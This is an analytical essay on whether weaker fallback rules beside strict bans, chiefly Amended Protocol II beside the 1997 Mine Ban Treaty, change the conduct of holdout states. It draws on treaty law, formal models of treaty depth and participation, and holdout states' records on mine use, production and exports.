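# Do strict bans paired with weaker fallback rules raise compliance among states and companies that refuse to join?

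## Strict treaties, weaker parallel rules and the states that stay out

Two international agreements cover anti-personnel mines, which are small charges that explode when a person steps on them or trips a wire. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), restricts the mines but leaves them legal. India has refused to join the ban but belongs to the protocol. Having a weaker agreement available may lead states and companies that will never accept a complete ban to behave better, but they might have behaved just as well, or better, if the ban were the only agreement.

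A few terms will save words later. The strict treaty is the more demanding instrument of a pair, usually a complete ban. A fallback instrument is a weaker rule on the same subject that actors outside the strict treaty can accept, whether another treaty, a national policy or a voluntary pledge. The two side by side make a two-tier regime, and a state or company that could join the strict instrument and refuses is a holdout. (Diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons use "two-tier approach" for something else, a plan to ban some of those weapons and regulate the rest.)

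### How a treaty binds a state, and how a state gets out

Treaty law rests on consent. Its general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states concluded in 1969 and the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in 1980. For large weapons treaties, a government usually signs first and later ratifies by depositing a formal document, often after its parliament has debated the text. Signature alone does not bind the state to the treaty's rules, but Article 18 requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it will not join.

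The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect. Burkina Faso supplied the fortieth in September 1998, according to *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the treaty became law for its members on 1 March 1999. Signing closed that day, but states that had not signed can still join in a single step, called accession. The Marshall Islands signed before the deadline but did not ratify until 12 March 2025. It was the last signatory to do so, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly survey from the campaigners who pressed for the ban.

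Some treaties let a state join with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter certain provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention permits a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all reservations. The ICRC guide calls this unusual in humanitarian law and explains that the negotiators thought exceptions would undermine a total ban.

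That clause affects what kind of state stays outside the mine ban. The United States wanted to keep mines for the Korean peninsula, and Israel says it needs them along some of its borders. If the treaty allowed reservations, such states might join with an exception for those areas. Because it does not, they must accept the whole ban or stay out, and any partial commitment has to be made in another instrument. The American policy of 2022 was in effect a reservation made outside the treaty. The UN disarmament office's *Siem Reap Angkor* (UNODA, 2025), published for the treaty's annual meeting, records in its table of holdouts' stated positions that Washington undertook to follow the ban's key provisions everywhere except in the context of Korea.

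A treaty's exit clause sets the terms on which states may leave it. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally bars withdrawal, and members that may leave must give twelve months' notice. The Mine Ban Treaty lets a member leave six months after it notifies the UN Secretary-General, the Security Council and the other members. If the member is at war when the six months end, it stays in the treaty until the fighting ends. Without this rule, according to the ICRC guide, the treaty's protections could expire just when people most needed them.

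Both parts of the withdrawal clause have recently applied. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025. Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 and left the treaty with 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine could not leave because it was at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and the other members answered in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. A fallback instrument can be far easier to drop. The American policy of 2022 was an executive branch decision, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded it by memo on 2 December 2025, without a notice period.

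Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. The convention covers only agreements between states. A company cannot ratify a treaty, so a treaty applies to it only through the national law of a member state. Any further commitments are pledges the company chooses to make.

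The exception is customary international law. It consists of rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. Article 38 allows a treaty's rule to bind outsiders if it becomes custom. According to the ICRC guide, two old customary rules already apply to mines. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they may not use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. These rules bind Russia and India as much as Norway. Under Article 43, they also continue to bind a state that withdraws from a treaty.

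A complete ban on mines is harder to establish as customary law, because several holdouts openly say they have no such duty. Cuba holds that it cannot renounce mines while it must defend its sovereignty. Egypt calls the possession, production and stockpiling of conventional weapons a sovereign right. As long as important holdouts take such positions, any restraint they show beyond the old rules is a policy that a government can change.

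### What a weaker rule beside a ban can do

Four things can happen, and several of them can happen in the same country.

Holdouts may accept the weaker rule and change what they do. Pakistan says that it has made only detectable mines since 1 January 1997, the kind of measure Amended Protocol II requires, and that it bans all mine exports. Making mines detectable may well prevent harm to a child or a deminer, but it meets none of the Mine Ban Treaty's rules, because the treaty forbids every anti-personnel mine. The export ban does match one of the treaty's rules, so it counts as partial compliance, which means that a state outside the treaty follows some of its rules, or follows them some of the time.

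Holdouts may also follow the ban in practice without joining it because of the strict treaty itself, not the fallback, an effect called spillover. Global Rift credits the mine ban with a good deal of spillover, arguing that the treaty made the weapon shameful and that even major holdouts largely avoided it for years. The political scientist Adam Bower makes a more general argument in *Norm development without the great powers*, a 2012 dissertation on the mine ban and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Bower contends that middle powers can create a "community of obligation" that affects even the states that reject it. Bower also concludes that a rigorous treaty with members missing can spread a norm better than a weaker agreement that includes the great powers. If so, the fallback adds little, and campaigners should put their effort into the ban.

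A weaker rule can instead serve as a reason to refuse the ban. India told the treaty's members in 2022 that it belongs to Amended Protocol II, which in its view allows for the defence needs of states with "long and difficult borders". Pakistan praised the protocol's "balanced approach" a year later. It is hard to tell how much the protocol influences either state's refusal. UNODA lists 31 holdouts and gives a stated position for 28 of them, and only India and Pakistan present the protocol as a better-balanced alternative. Iran makes nearly the same case as India, citing long land borders and legitimate military requirements, but never mentions the protocol. So India would probably have stayed out anyway, and the protocol gives it a respectable justification. That could still matter if it makes refusal diplomatically easier for a wavering government.

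Finally, a weaker rule may lead to downgrading, in which states leave the strict treaty or never join it because the weaker rule is an acceptable alternative. The five European departures cannot be called downgrading without evidence that the fallback made leaving easier. The departing governments cited the danger from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025), and a state can leave a ban for that reason whether or not a weaker rule exists. States that would have joined the ban if there had been no weaker rule are even harder to identify, because they never file a notice of withdrawal.

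### Why compliance figures mislead

Under the mine ban, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, according to the latest figures in Global Rift. The difference between the members' record and the holdouts' record is not necessarily the effect of the treaty.

States tend to join treaties whose rules they already meet. Canada, for example, destroyed its stockpile of 92,551 mines in 1997 before ratifying the treaty on 3 December that year. A comparison of members with non-members then gives membership credit for good behaviour that came first, a problem social scientists call selection bias. The bias is hard to correct because a treaty can also change a state's behaviour before it joins. Canada's government was the treaty's chief sponsor and may have destroyed the mines because a ban was coming, in which case the treaty did cause the destruction.

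Selection distorts the figures for the fallback rule in the same way. Governments that accept a rule that mines must be detectable may be those whose factories could switch to making them cheaply.

The states outside the mine ban treaty that use no mines in a given year are largely states at peace, so their restraint is weak evidence that the ban influences them. Saudi Arabia says it has never used or produced anti-personnel mines, and South Korea told the treaty's members in 2025 that it had laid none for several years. Both statements may be true, but either country might act differently under attack. Landmine Monitor names Myanmar and Russia as states outside the treaty that used mines extensively, and both were fighting.

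Some members do not comply either. According to UNODA's 2025 figures, Ukraine still had about 3.4 million mines to destroy and Greece about 261,000. The treaty allows four years, but neither country had given a completion date. UN News also relayed signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025. Claims that non-members make about their own conduct also warrant suspicion. Russia said in 2017 that it had stopped making the most dangerous blast mines, but the 2026 Monitor, according to Global Rift's summary, lists Russia among the states that appear to be producing or developing anti-personnel mines.

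### Telling cause from coincidence

Nobody can observe the 1990s without the treaty, so the evidence has to come from imperfect comparisons. The easiest is between states' behaviour before and after it. Egypt dates its moratorium on producing and exporting mines to the 1980s, and Israel and South Korea stopped exports in 1994 and 1995, all too early for the ban or Amended Protocol II to be the cause. Singapore's changes follow roughly the pattern spillover should produce. In May 1996 it suspended exports of mines that lacked a self-neutralising mechanism, and in February 1998, two months after the signing ceremony in Ottawa, it extended the moratorium to all anti-personnel mines and made it indefinite.

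Even so, the timing of holdouts' policy changes cannot show whether the treaty or the campaign behind it caused them. The Red Cross and a coalition of non-governmental groups had been documenting civilian casualties and lobbying governments since the early 1990s. Their campaign could have led to both the treaty and the Israeli and South Korean moratoria, and a holdout that changed its policy in 1998 may have been responding to the campaigners.

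A second comparison is between holdouts that accepted the fallback and those that did not. If the weaker rule works, states that accepted it should lay fewer mines, or mark and clear them better, than states with similar borders and enemies that did not. With only about 30 holdouts, close matches are scarce. States also chose whether to accept the fallback, so this comparison is subject to selection bias too.

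Wartime behaviour is better evidence than either, because it shows what a government does when restraint puts it at a military disadvantage. The older record is discouraging for weak rules. Military experts working for the ICRC studied 26 conflicts from the Second World War onwards and found that armies had rarely used anti-personnel mines as the law and their own doctrine required, and that even well-trained professional forces struggled to do so. The American record is evidence in the ban's favour. The United States fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001 and, by Abramson's account, used anti-personnel mines in a single isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. Restraint by an army that had the weapon and occasion to use it is much better evidence than restraint by a country at peace. It isn't conclusive, since American forces had other ways to hold ground and a poorer army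 might have found abstaining harder.

The remaining evidence is the reasons governments give, which are easy to state and sometimes worth very little. At the treaty's 2019 review conference, Myanmar's delegation listed its efforts in line with the ban's "spirit", but by 2025, after a military coup, the country was one of the heaviest users of antipersonnel mines. A stated reason is stronger evidence when the policy copies the rule. The American policy of 2022 named the Ottawa Convention and followed it provision by provision outside Korea, which was not a coincidence. A reason is also stronger evidence when later events can test it. Morocco says it stays out only because of the dispute over Western Sahara. Azerbaijan has said it will consider joining once it has cleared its conflict zones and the region is secure. If either government still refuses after its condition is met, it had another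 reason.

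## What theory and large studies predict when a weaker rule sits beside a ban

Political scientists usually describe the choice between strict and weak treaties as a trade-off between depth and participation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty requires a lot of each member, so fewer governments should want to join, and a treaty that nearly every government joins may have attracted them by requiring very little. Their example is the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to protect that sea, which won consensus by leaving out any meaningful limit on dumping. Pollution kept rising.

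The same definition explains why a good compliance record is weak evidence that a treaty changed what states do. Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties, with hardly any punishment for those that don't. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, when the orchestras had switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. A fallback instrument is easy to follow almost by design, so holdouts should comply with it well whether or not it changes their behavior.

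Deeper treaties are also harder to sustain. Downs and colleagues consider two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut them by 5 percent, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to stop either from cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. For cuts above about 37 percent, even the threat of ending the deal forever isn't enough. By this reasoning, a complete ban needs either serious enforcement or members who would have given up the weapon anyway.

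### When each state can have its own limit

The best-known formal version of the trade-off is a voting model that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998. Treaty members vote on one limit for everybody, and the middle member's preference wins, so each reluctant state that joins loosens the limit for the rest. Suppose eleven states are ranked by how much pollution each wants to emit, from least to most. If all eleven join, the limit is the one the sixth state wants, but if only the five cleanest join, it is the one the third state wants.

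In 2004 Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this result comes from the single limit. Gilligan's model lets the limits differ. Each state *i* chooses a level *x* of some harmful activity, prefers a level *z* for itself, and would like every other state at zero. Its payoff is

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ x_j², summed over all the other states *j*.

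Without a treaty every state sits at its own preferred level, and all of them could do better by cutting together.

In the model, one state drawn at random proposes which states to invite and a separate limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, there is no treaty that round and a new draw follows. Once a treaty exists, members punish a state that cheats by returning to their own preferred levels for a fixed time. The proposer therefore sets each limit just loose enough for the state to sign and comply, so states with the most to give up get looser limits.

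Gilligan's numerical example has five states. Four prefer a pollution level of 1 and the fifth, a heavy polluter, prefers 2. In a treaty of all five, the proposer gets a limit of 0.51, the three other cleaner states get 0.11 each and the heavy polluter gets 1.34, for a total of about 2.18. If the heavy polluter is left out, it stays at 2, the proposer's limit falls to 0.47, the other three states' limits rise to 0.33 each, and the total rises to about 3.47. The other three cut more when the heavy polluter joins because they gain from its reduction, and the proposer can ask for deeper cuts in return.

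The model assumes that a reluctant state's refusal would block the treaty for everyone, which is rarely true of real treaties. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. The heavy polluter in the example signs only to avoid blocking the treaty, since its payoff is higher outside (−0.55) than inside (−0.74). The Mine Ban Treaty took effect without the consent of India or Russia, so a country could refuse to join, keep its mines and still benefit from its neighbours giving up theirs. The model also assumes that members can't withhold the treaty's benefits from outsiders, though trade clauses in some environmental treaties try to do so.

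A more basic problem with applying Gilligan to bans is that a ban sets the same limit, zero, for every member. A two-tier regime sets zero for willing states and a looser limit for the rest, which I think makes it a crude version of Gilligan's treaty. But in Gilligan's model the proposer decides which state gets which limit. In a two-tier regime each state picks its own tier, so a state that would have accepted the ban can pick the weaker rule instead.

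A widely joined fallback may also be hard to tighten later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a 2021 paper on the world trade system, raises the possibility that an agreement that starts out broad and deep becomes less effective as members join. It tests this idea on trade bodies because they decide by consensus. The CCW does too, so states that are satisfied with Amended Protocol II can block stricter rules.

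### When states can choose their rule

*Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt 2018) models this kind of choice between rules. Each international institution sets a minimum standard and rewards the states that meet it. A state's loss from joining equals the distance it has to move to meet the standard, and it picks whichever institution leaves it best off.

The effect of overlapping institutions depends on whether their rewards are substitutes. Development banks are Pratt's example of substitutes, because a $20 million loan pays for the same project whichever bank lends it. Governments borrow from the bank with the easiest conditions, and the stricter banks keep only borrowers that already met their terms. With election observers, approval from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe is worth more to a government than approval from the Southern African Development Community, which certified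 Zimbabwe's 2013 election despite widespread evidence of misconduct. Some governments will therefore hold a cleaner election to earn the more valuable approval. Pratt concludes that overlapping institutions can't increase policy change when they are substitutes, but can when the stricter one's reward is worth enough more.

Much of the reward for joining a weapons ban is reputation. If other governments and the public consider membership in Amended Protocol II nearly as respectable as membership in the Mine Ban Treaty, the two are substitutes, and the weaker protocol is likely to draw states away from the ban.

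Pratt's hopeful result may not carry over to a weaker rule beside a ban. It compares one institution with three, and the gain comes from a newcomer that is stricter than the original. Pratt's formulas also count how many states change their policy, not how far each one moves, although Pratt defines the depth of cooperation as the total change. A calculation under Pratt's rules, using invented figures, shows why both points matter. In it, 100 states are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (no restraint) to 1. A strict treaty requires 0.8 and is worth 0.4 to a member, while a weaker rule requires 0.2 and is worth 0.2.

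| Rules available | States that change policy | Total movement along the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Strict treaty only | 40 | 8 |
| Weaker rule only | 20 | 2 |
| Both, strict treaty worth more | 40 | 4 |
| Both, each worth 0.4 | 20 | 2 |

Adding the weaker rule to the strict treaty leaves the number of states that change at 40 but halves the total movement, even though the strict treaty still offers twice the reward. The loss comes from downgrading by the 20 states between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the strict treaty alone, they moved up to 0.8. With the weaker rule in place, they stay where they are, because they already satisfy it and collect its smaller reward without changing. The 20 states at the bottom, which ignored the strict treaty when it stood alone, now move up to 0.2.

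By contrast, adding a strict treaty to an existing weaker rule doubles the movement from 2 to 4. The landmine agreements followed roughly that order, with the protocol in 1996 and the ban in 1997. Whether two tiers beat one therefore depends partly on which one would otherwise have existed alone. It also depends on how states are distributed. Assuming an even spread favors the strict treaty, and if most of the refusers are far below its standard, a fallback has more to gain and less to lose.

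Pratt tested the theory by comparing changes in states that had just gained access to a new institution with changes in similar states that had not. The election data ran from 1980 to 2015, with 1,901 country-years left after matching. Election quality rose in the countries that gained a new observer group and stayed flat in the others. For development banks, with 796 matched country-years, a new bank made no detectable difference to economic regulation. Both results fit the theory, but the null result for banks would also fit many other theories. The election data count the observer groups a government could invite but don't separate strict newcomers from lax ones, so they can't show what happens when somebody adds a weak option beneath a strict one. The published version, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (Pratt 2023), keeps the argument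 and the election case but replaces development banks with forest carbon offsets.

### Ten states and two rules

The disagreement is about a few quantities, and a hypothetical example shows how they interact. Six of ten states accept a ban and four refuse. A state that fully complies with the ban prevents 10 units of harm, and one that complies with the fallback prevents 4.

The ban alone prevents 60 units, and a weak rule that all ten accept prevents 40. Both together prevent 76, because the four that refuse the ban add 16 by following the weak rule, so the two-tier regime is clearly the best choice at this point.

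If members can also downgrade, each one that moves from the ban to the fallback lowers the total by 6 units, from 76 to 70, then 64, then 58. After the third move, the pair is worse than the ban alone.

All this assumes that the refusers would do nothing if there were only a ban. Suppose instead that the ban alone shames each of them into preventing 3 units, so that it prevents 72 in total. If the fallback raises each refuser to 4, the pair still prevents 76, but that is only 4 more than the ban alone. One downgrade would cut the total to 70, making the pair worse than the ban alone.

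In general the fallback helps as long as

H × (f − s) > D × (b − f),

where *H* is the number of holdouts, *D* the number of members that downgrade, *b* and *f* are the harm that a state prevents under the ban and the fallback, and *s* is the spillover, the harm that a holdout would prevent with only the ban in place. The awkward thing about this inequality is that *s* and *D* are the hardest terms to observe, and the answer is very sensitive to both.

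These results depend heavily on some of the assumptions. If spillover and the fallback added up, so that a refuser under both prevented 7 units, the pair would prevent 88 units against 72 for the ban alone, and a single downgrade would not matter much. However, a ban that loses members may also lose some of its power to shame outsiders, in which case each departure would reduce the total prevented by more than 6 units.

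The least realistic assumption is that all states count the same. A weak rule that cut mine use by Russia or Myanmar could outweigh the departure of several countries that would never have laid mines. But if the only holdouts to accept the fallback are at peace, the 16 extra units represent little real reduction in mine use.

### What the large studies found

There is better evidence on who joins treaties than on what treaties do. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues hand-coded a set of design features in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They adjusted for subject matter and for how long each treaty had been open.

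Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications. This supports the trade-off between strict terms and wide membership, and it is relevant to bans because they set a specific target of zero. But provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on joining. Provisions for settling disputes were associated with 29 percent more ratifications, financial or technical help for all members with 79 percent more, and help for developing countries with 648 percent more. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get members.

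I would not rely on the 648 percent figure. Bernauer and colleagues point out that negotiators probably put aid into the treaties that need poor countries to join, so some of these treaties would have been widely ratified anyway. They also can't rule out that many enforcement clauses are too weak to deter anyone. Their sample contains only treaties that survived negotiation, so if diplomats softened targets beforehand to get countries to join, the true deterrent effect of strict rules is larger than 30 percent.

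Their data include two treaties that resemble a two-tier regime. The UN's 1992 climate convention, which set no binding emission targets, had 170 ratifications in their count, and its Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for a group of countries, had 109. The protocol was five years younger, which explains some of the gap. More states accepted the softer treaty, but the count can't show whether any of the 61 states that ratified only the convention would have joined Kyoto if the convention had not existed.

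The broadest evidence on whether treaties work once states have joined them is discouraging. It comes from a ten-year review led by Steven Hoffman and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, and pooled the 82 stronger studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not.

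The team pooled Z-statistics, which measure how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. This let them analyze studies of torture and tariffs together, but the pooled result shows only how strong the evidence for an effect is, not how large the effect is. A treaty that prevented a modest amount of harm could look like a failure if the data were noisy.

Even so, the result should lower expectations for fallback instruments. In the ten-state example, a state that accepts the weaker rule prevents 4 units. If the true figure is 1, the pair prevents 64 units, against 60 for the ban alone. If one state then moved from the ban to the weaker rule, the total would fall by 9 to 55, less than the ban prevents alone.

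Hoffman's team found that enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that might help outside trade and finance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, recommends it for that reason. York University's *Landmark study finds most international treaties ineffective* reports that complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules were not linked to better results. These findings are close to what Downs and colleagues argued in 1996. They are a little harder to reconcile with the view of Bernauer and colleagues that enforcement clauses are mostly for show, since such clauses seem unlikely to improve results. The two samples cover different treaties, so perhaps the stronger clauses are mainly in Hoffman's.

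How well a rule can be enforced also depends on what it regulates. Downs and colleagues discuss the case of oil pollution from tankers. For over two decades, tankers released three to thirty times what an international limit on discharges at sea allowed. In 1978 governments began requiring a particular design of ballast tank instead. Compliance was almost perfect, because inspectors could see the tank and a ship without the right certificate risked detention in port, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. A ban on having a weapon is more like the tank rule, and a rule on using it responsibly is more like the discharge limit. If so, fallback instruments that regulate use are harder to enforce as well as less ambitious.

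### Effects on states that never join

Hoffman's study has a finding that bears on spillover, though neither of these large studies was designed to measure it. The effects the team did detect came mainly through socialisation, in which governments come to accept an expectation while negotiating and discussing a rule. Ratification added much less, and entry into force added nothing. If that is right, a strict treaty could well change the conduct of states that took part in the talks or the debate and then refused to sign. Bower's argument that the mine ban influenced states that rejected it depends on a mechanism of this kind. The support is only indirect, since the governments that negotiations influence may usually be the ones that go on to join.

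Spillover also distorts the studies. In the version of the ten-state example where the ban alone moves each refuser by 3 units, a researcher who compares members with refusers finds a difference of 7 units per state, multiplies by six members and concludes that the ban prevented 42 units, although it actually prevented 72. The more a ban influences refusers, the weaker it looks in this comparison, so some of the treaties in Hoffman's review may have done more than their evaluations could detect. Selection bias has the opposite effect, making bans look more effective than they are.

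A survey experiment can avoid the selection problem by telling a random half of respondents in a holdout country about a ban, then asking all of them what their government should do. But it measures opinion, which may not matter to a general deciding whether to mine a border. Conduct in war is better evidence. The study of armed groups that cannot join the mine treaty has a particular advantage, because these groups can't choose a weaker commitment over a treaty that was never open to them.

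## Anti-personnel mines: the 1997 ban and the 1996 protocol

Mines come closest to a test of these predictions. The fallback, Amended Protocol II, took effect in December 1998 and the Mine Ban Treaty in March 1999, and several states that refused the ban have been in armed conflicts since.

### How a weak protocol led to a ban

The weaker rule, the 1996 protocol, came first. The CCW had included a protocol on mines since 1980, but that version did little more than forbid armies to aim mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately, and it did not cover civil wars. In 1993 France called for a conference to revise it, and the talks lasted three years. The CCW works by consensus, so any delegation that wanted to keep a certain kind of mine could block a text that banned it. The revised protocol therefore set conditions on how armies may use mines.

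The protocol also lacks any real means of checking compliance. According to a U.S. Senate report, U.S. goals for the revision included an effective verification mechanism and a rule making whoever lays mines responsible for them. The final text contains the rule, but it has annual reports and an annual conference instead of the verification mechanism.

Governments adopted the amended protocol on 3 May 1996. By then the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and a growing number of governments wanted a total ban, and even some delegations that welcomed the new text treated it as a stopgap. According to the United Nations record of the conference, one speaker expected it to reduce the harm from careless mine-laying and serve as a basis for further efforts to eliminate the mines.

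About two weeks later, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 105-21*, President Clinton pledged to lead a global effort against anti-personnel mines and stopped American forces from using most types. That November his government proposed a UN General Assembly resolution urging states to pursue a ban. Canada moved faster, and at a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign one. Governments that wanted a ban then drafted it among themselves, in what became known as the Ottawa process, so an objecting state could no longer stop the others. The United States proposed amendments at the final negotiations in Oslo, did not get what it wanted and stayed out of the treaty, although the preamble welcomes the General Assembly resolution that the United States had sponsored.

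Axworthy gave non-governmental organisations much of the credit, in a passage quoted at the start of Rutherford (2000), *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*. Opponents disliked the process as much as the ban. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that the process undermined responsible diplomacy and national sovereignty, and that the United States should pursue arms control through serious negotiation instead. The CCW talks that produced the 1996 protocol had been a negotiation of that kind.

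The weaker 1996 protocol did not keep most states from joining the 1997 ban. *Landmines and destruction efforts*, Blom's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 131 members of the ban in January 2003 and only 68 members of the protocol a month earlier. Stricter treaties usually attract fewer members. The ban probably attracted more because it demanded little of governments that had no mines or no use for them, and those governments also had no pressing need for technical standards on laying mines. However, membership totals count a small island state the same as China, and the protocol matters mainly for states like China.

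### The two texts, rule by rule

The full texts are the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) for the protocol and *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* for the ban.

| Subject | Amended Protocol II | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Legal against military objectives, under conditions | Illegal in all circumstances |
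| Detectability | Signal equal to at least 8 grams of iron | No exception for detectable mines |
| Self-destruction | Compulsory for mines delivered from a distance and for hand-laid mines outside fenced areas | No exception for self-destructing mines |
| Marking and fencing | Compulsory around long-lived mines | Compulsory around existing minefields until clearance |
| Time to comply | Up to nine years for older mines | Four years for stockpiles, ten for minefields |
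| Transfer | Only to states, and only mines that meet the rules | Only for destruction or for training deminers |
| Production and stockpiles | No limit on numbers | Illegal, apart from a minimum stock for training |
| Clearance | Without delay once fighting ends, or keep the area fenced | Within ten years, with extensions of up to ten |
| Checking | Annual reports, consultation | Annual reports, fact-finding missions |

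The detectability rule exists because deminers search with metal detectors, which can miss a mine made almost entirely of plastic. Every anti-personnel mine made after 1 January 1997 must contain enough metal to give the required signal, and before laying older mines, armies must attach something that gives the same signal.

The self-destruction rule covers anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an aircraft scatters 10,000 mines and the permitted 10 percent fail to self-destruct, 1,000 remain after a month. The backup must disable 990 of those, leaving 10 live mines after four months. A farmer can't tell the 10 live mines from the 990 disabled ones,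 so the land stays out of use until somebody clears it.

The 1996 protocol allows soldiers to lay mines by hand that last for decades if their army fences, marks and guards the area and clears it before leaving. The army may stop if enemy action forces it off the ground or makes the work impossible, but it must resume if it regains the ground. Whoever captures the minefield must protect it as far as feasible. These protections are therefore least reliable when a front line is moving, which is also when civilians are most likely to be fleeing across unfamiliar land.

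Governments could postpone the standards for older mines until as late as December 2007, nine years after the protocol took effect. In the meantime, they had to use those mines as little as feasible and could not export them.

The two treaties also define anti-personnel mines slightly differently. The protocol covers mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near, while the ban drops the word "primarily". A government could therefore argue that a mine with two purposes falls outside the protocol's anti-personnel rules. The treaties differ more in how they check compliance. A majority of the ban's members can send up to nine experts to investigate a member at 72 hours' notice, while the protocol provides only for talks between governments.

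The ban's preamble nevertheless welcomes the protocol and urges all states that have not yet ratified it to do so early. The ban also uses the protocol's marking standard for minefields awaiting clearance. States that join the ban still have good reason to join the protocol, because it also covers anti-vehicle mines and booby-traps.

### Holdouts with the fallback and holdouts without it

China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all refused the ban and accepted the protocol before 2022. Blom lists all of them except South Korea as bound by the protocol at the end of 2002. South Korea had joined in 2001, and Russia's inclusion looks like a mistake, because Russia did not ratify until 2005. So the protocol did not yet bind Russian forces when they used mines in Chechnya in 2001 and 2002. Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Syria joined neither treaty.

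The records below come mainly from Blom, who covers January 2001 to May 2002, and from Landmine Monitor's *A Global Overview of Banning Antipersonnel Mines* (2018). "None reported" means that neither survey lists any use by the government's forces.

| Holdout | Fallback | Use by government forces | Production in 2018 | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | None reported | Probably inactive | Moratorium |
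| India | Yes | 2001–02 | Probably active | Moratorium |
| Israel | Yes | None reported | Stopped | Moratorium |
| Pakistan | Yes | 2001–02 | Probably active | Moratorium |
| Russia | From 2005 | 2001–02, in Chechnya | Probably inactive | Moratorium |
| South Korea | Yes | None reported | Probably active | Moratorium |
| United States | Yes | One incident, 2002 | Stopped | Moratorium |
| Myanmar | No | Throughout | Probably active | No formal moratorium |
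| North Korea | No | None reported | Probably inactive | No formal moratorium |
| Iran | No | None reported | Probably inactive | Says it stopped in 1997 |
| Syria | No | Reported in 2017 | Not listed | No formal moratorium |

Holdouts inside and outside the protocol differ most clearly on exports. All seven inside it have formal export moratoria, and none of the four outside it does. Iran's claim to have stopped exporting mines is doubtful. Mine clearers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines dated 1999 and 2000, and in January 2002 Israel seized a ship carrying 311 more.

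The protocol is still a poor explanation for the split. It allows sales to other members, so a full moratorium goes well beyond it, and Israel and South Korea had stopped exporting before it existed. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports no confirmed trade since the 1990s, and the collapse began in the middle of that decade. Landmine Monitor attributes the decline to both the campaign and the stigma that the ban created. Of the two, only the campaign came early enough to have started the decline, although the ban may well have kept the trade from recovering. In June 2018 the organisers of Eurosatory, an arms fair in Paris, closed the stand of a private Indian company whose catalogue offered a bounding mine, which springs into the air before it explodes. France belongs to the ban, so its rules affected a company whose government had accepted only the protocol.

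The 1996 protocol has had no visible effect on mine production. Three of the four states that Landmine Monitor listed as most likely to be making mines in 2018 were members of the protocol. One was India, where purchase records showed private firms supplying mine components to a state-owned factory in February 2018. This did not violate the protocol, which lets members make as many detectable mines as they like.

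Changes in stockpiles are harder to interpret. Blom's estimates for 2002 were 110 million mines for China, 60 to 70 million for Russia and 11.2 million for the United States. By 2018, Landmine Monitor's estimates were less than 5 million for China, 26.5 million for Russia and 3 million for the United States, while those for India and Pakistan had not changed. Neither treaty obliges a holdout to destroy its mines. The protocol may have helped indirectly, because after 2007 a member could no longer lawfully lay its undetectable mines and had less reason to store them. Armies also routinely discard old ammunition. But the estimates are unreliable. Landmine Monitor's 1999 estimate for all states outside the ban is about 160 million, while Blom's figures imply about 220 million three years later. The total is unlikely to have grown by 60 million while governments were destroying mines.

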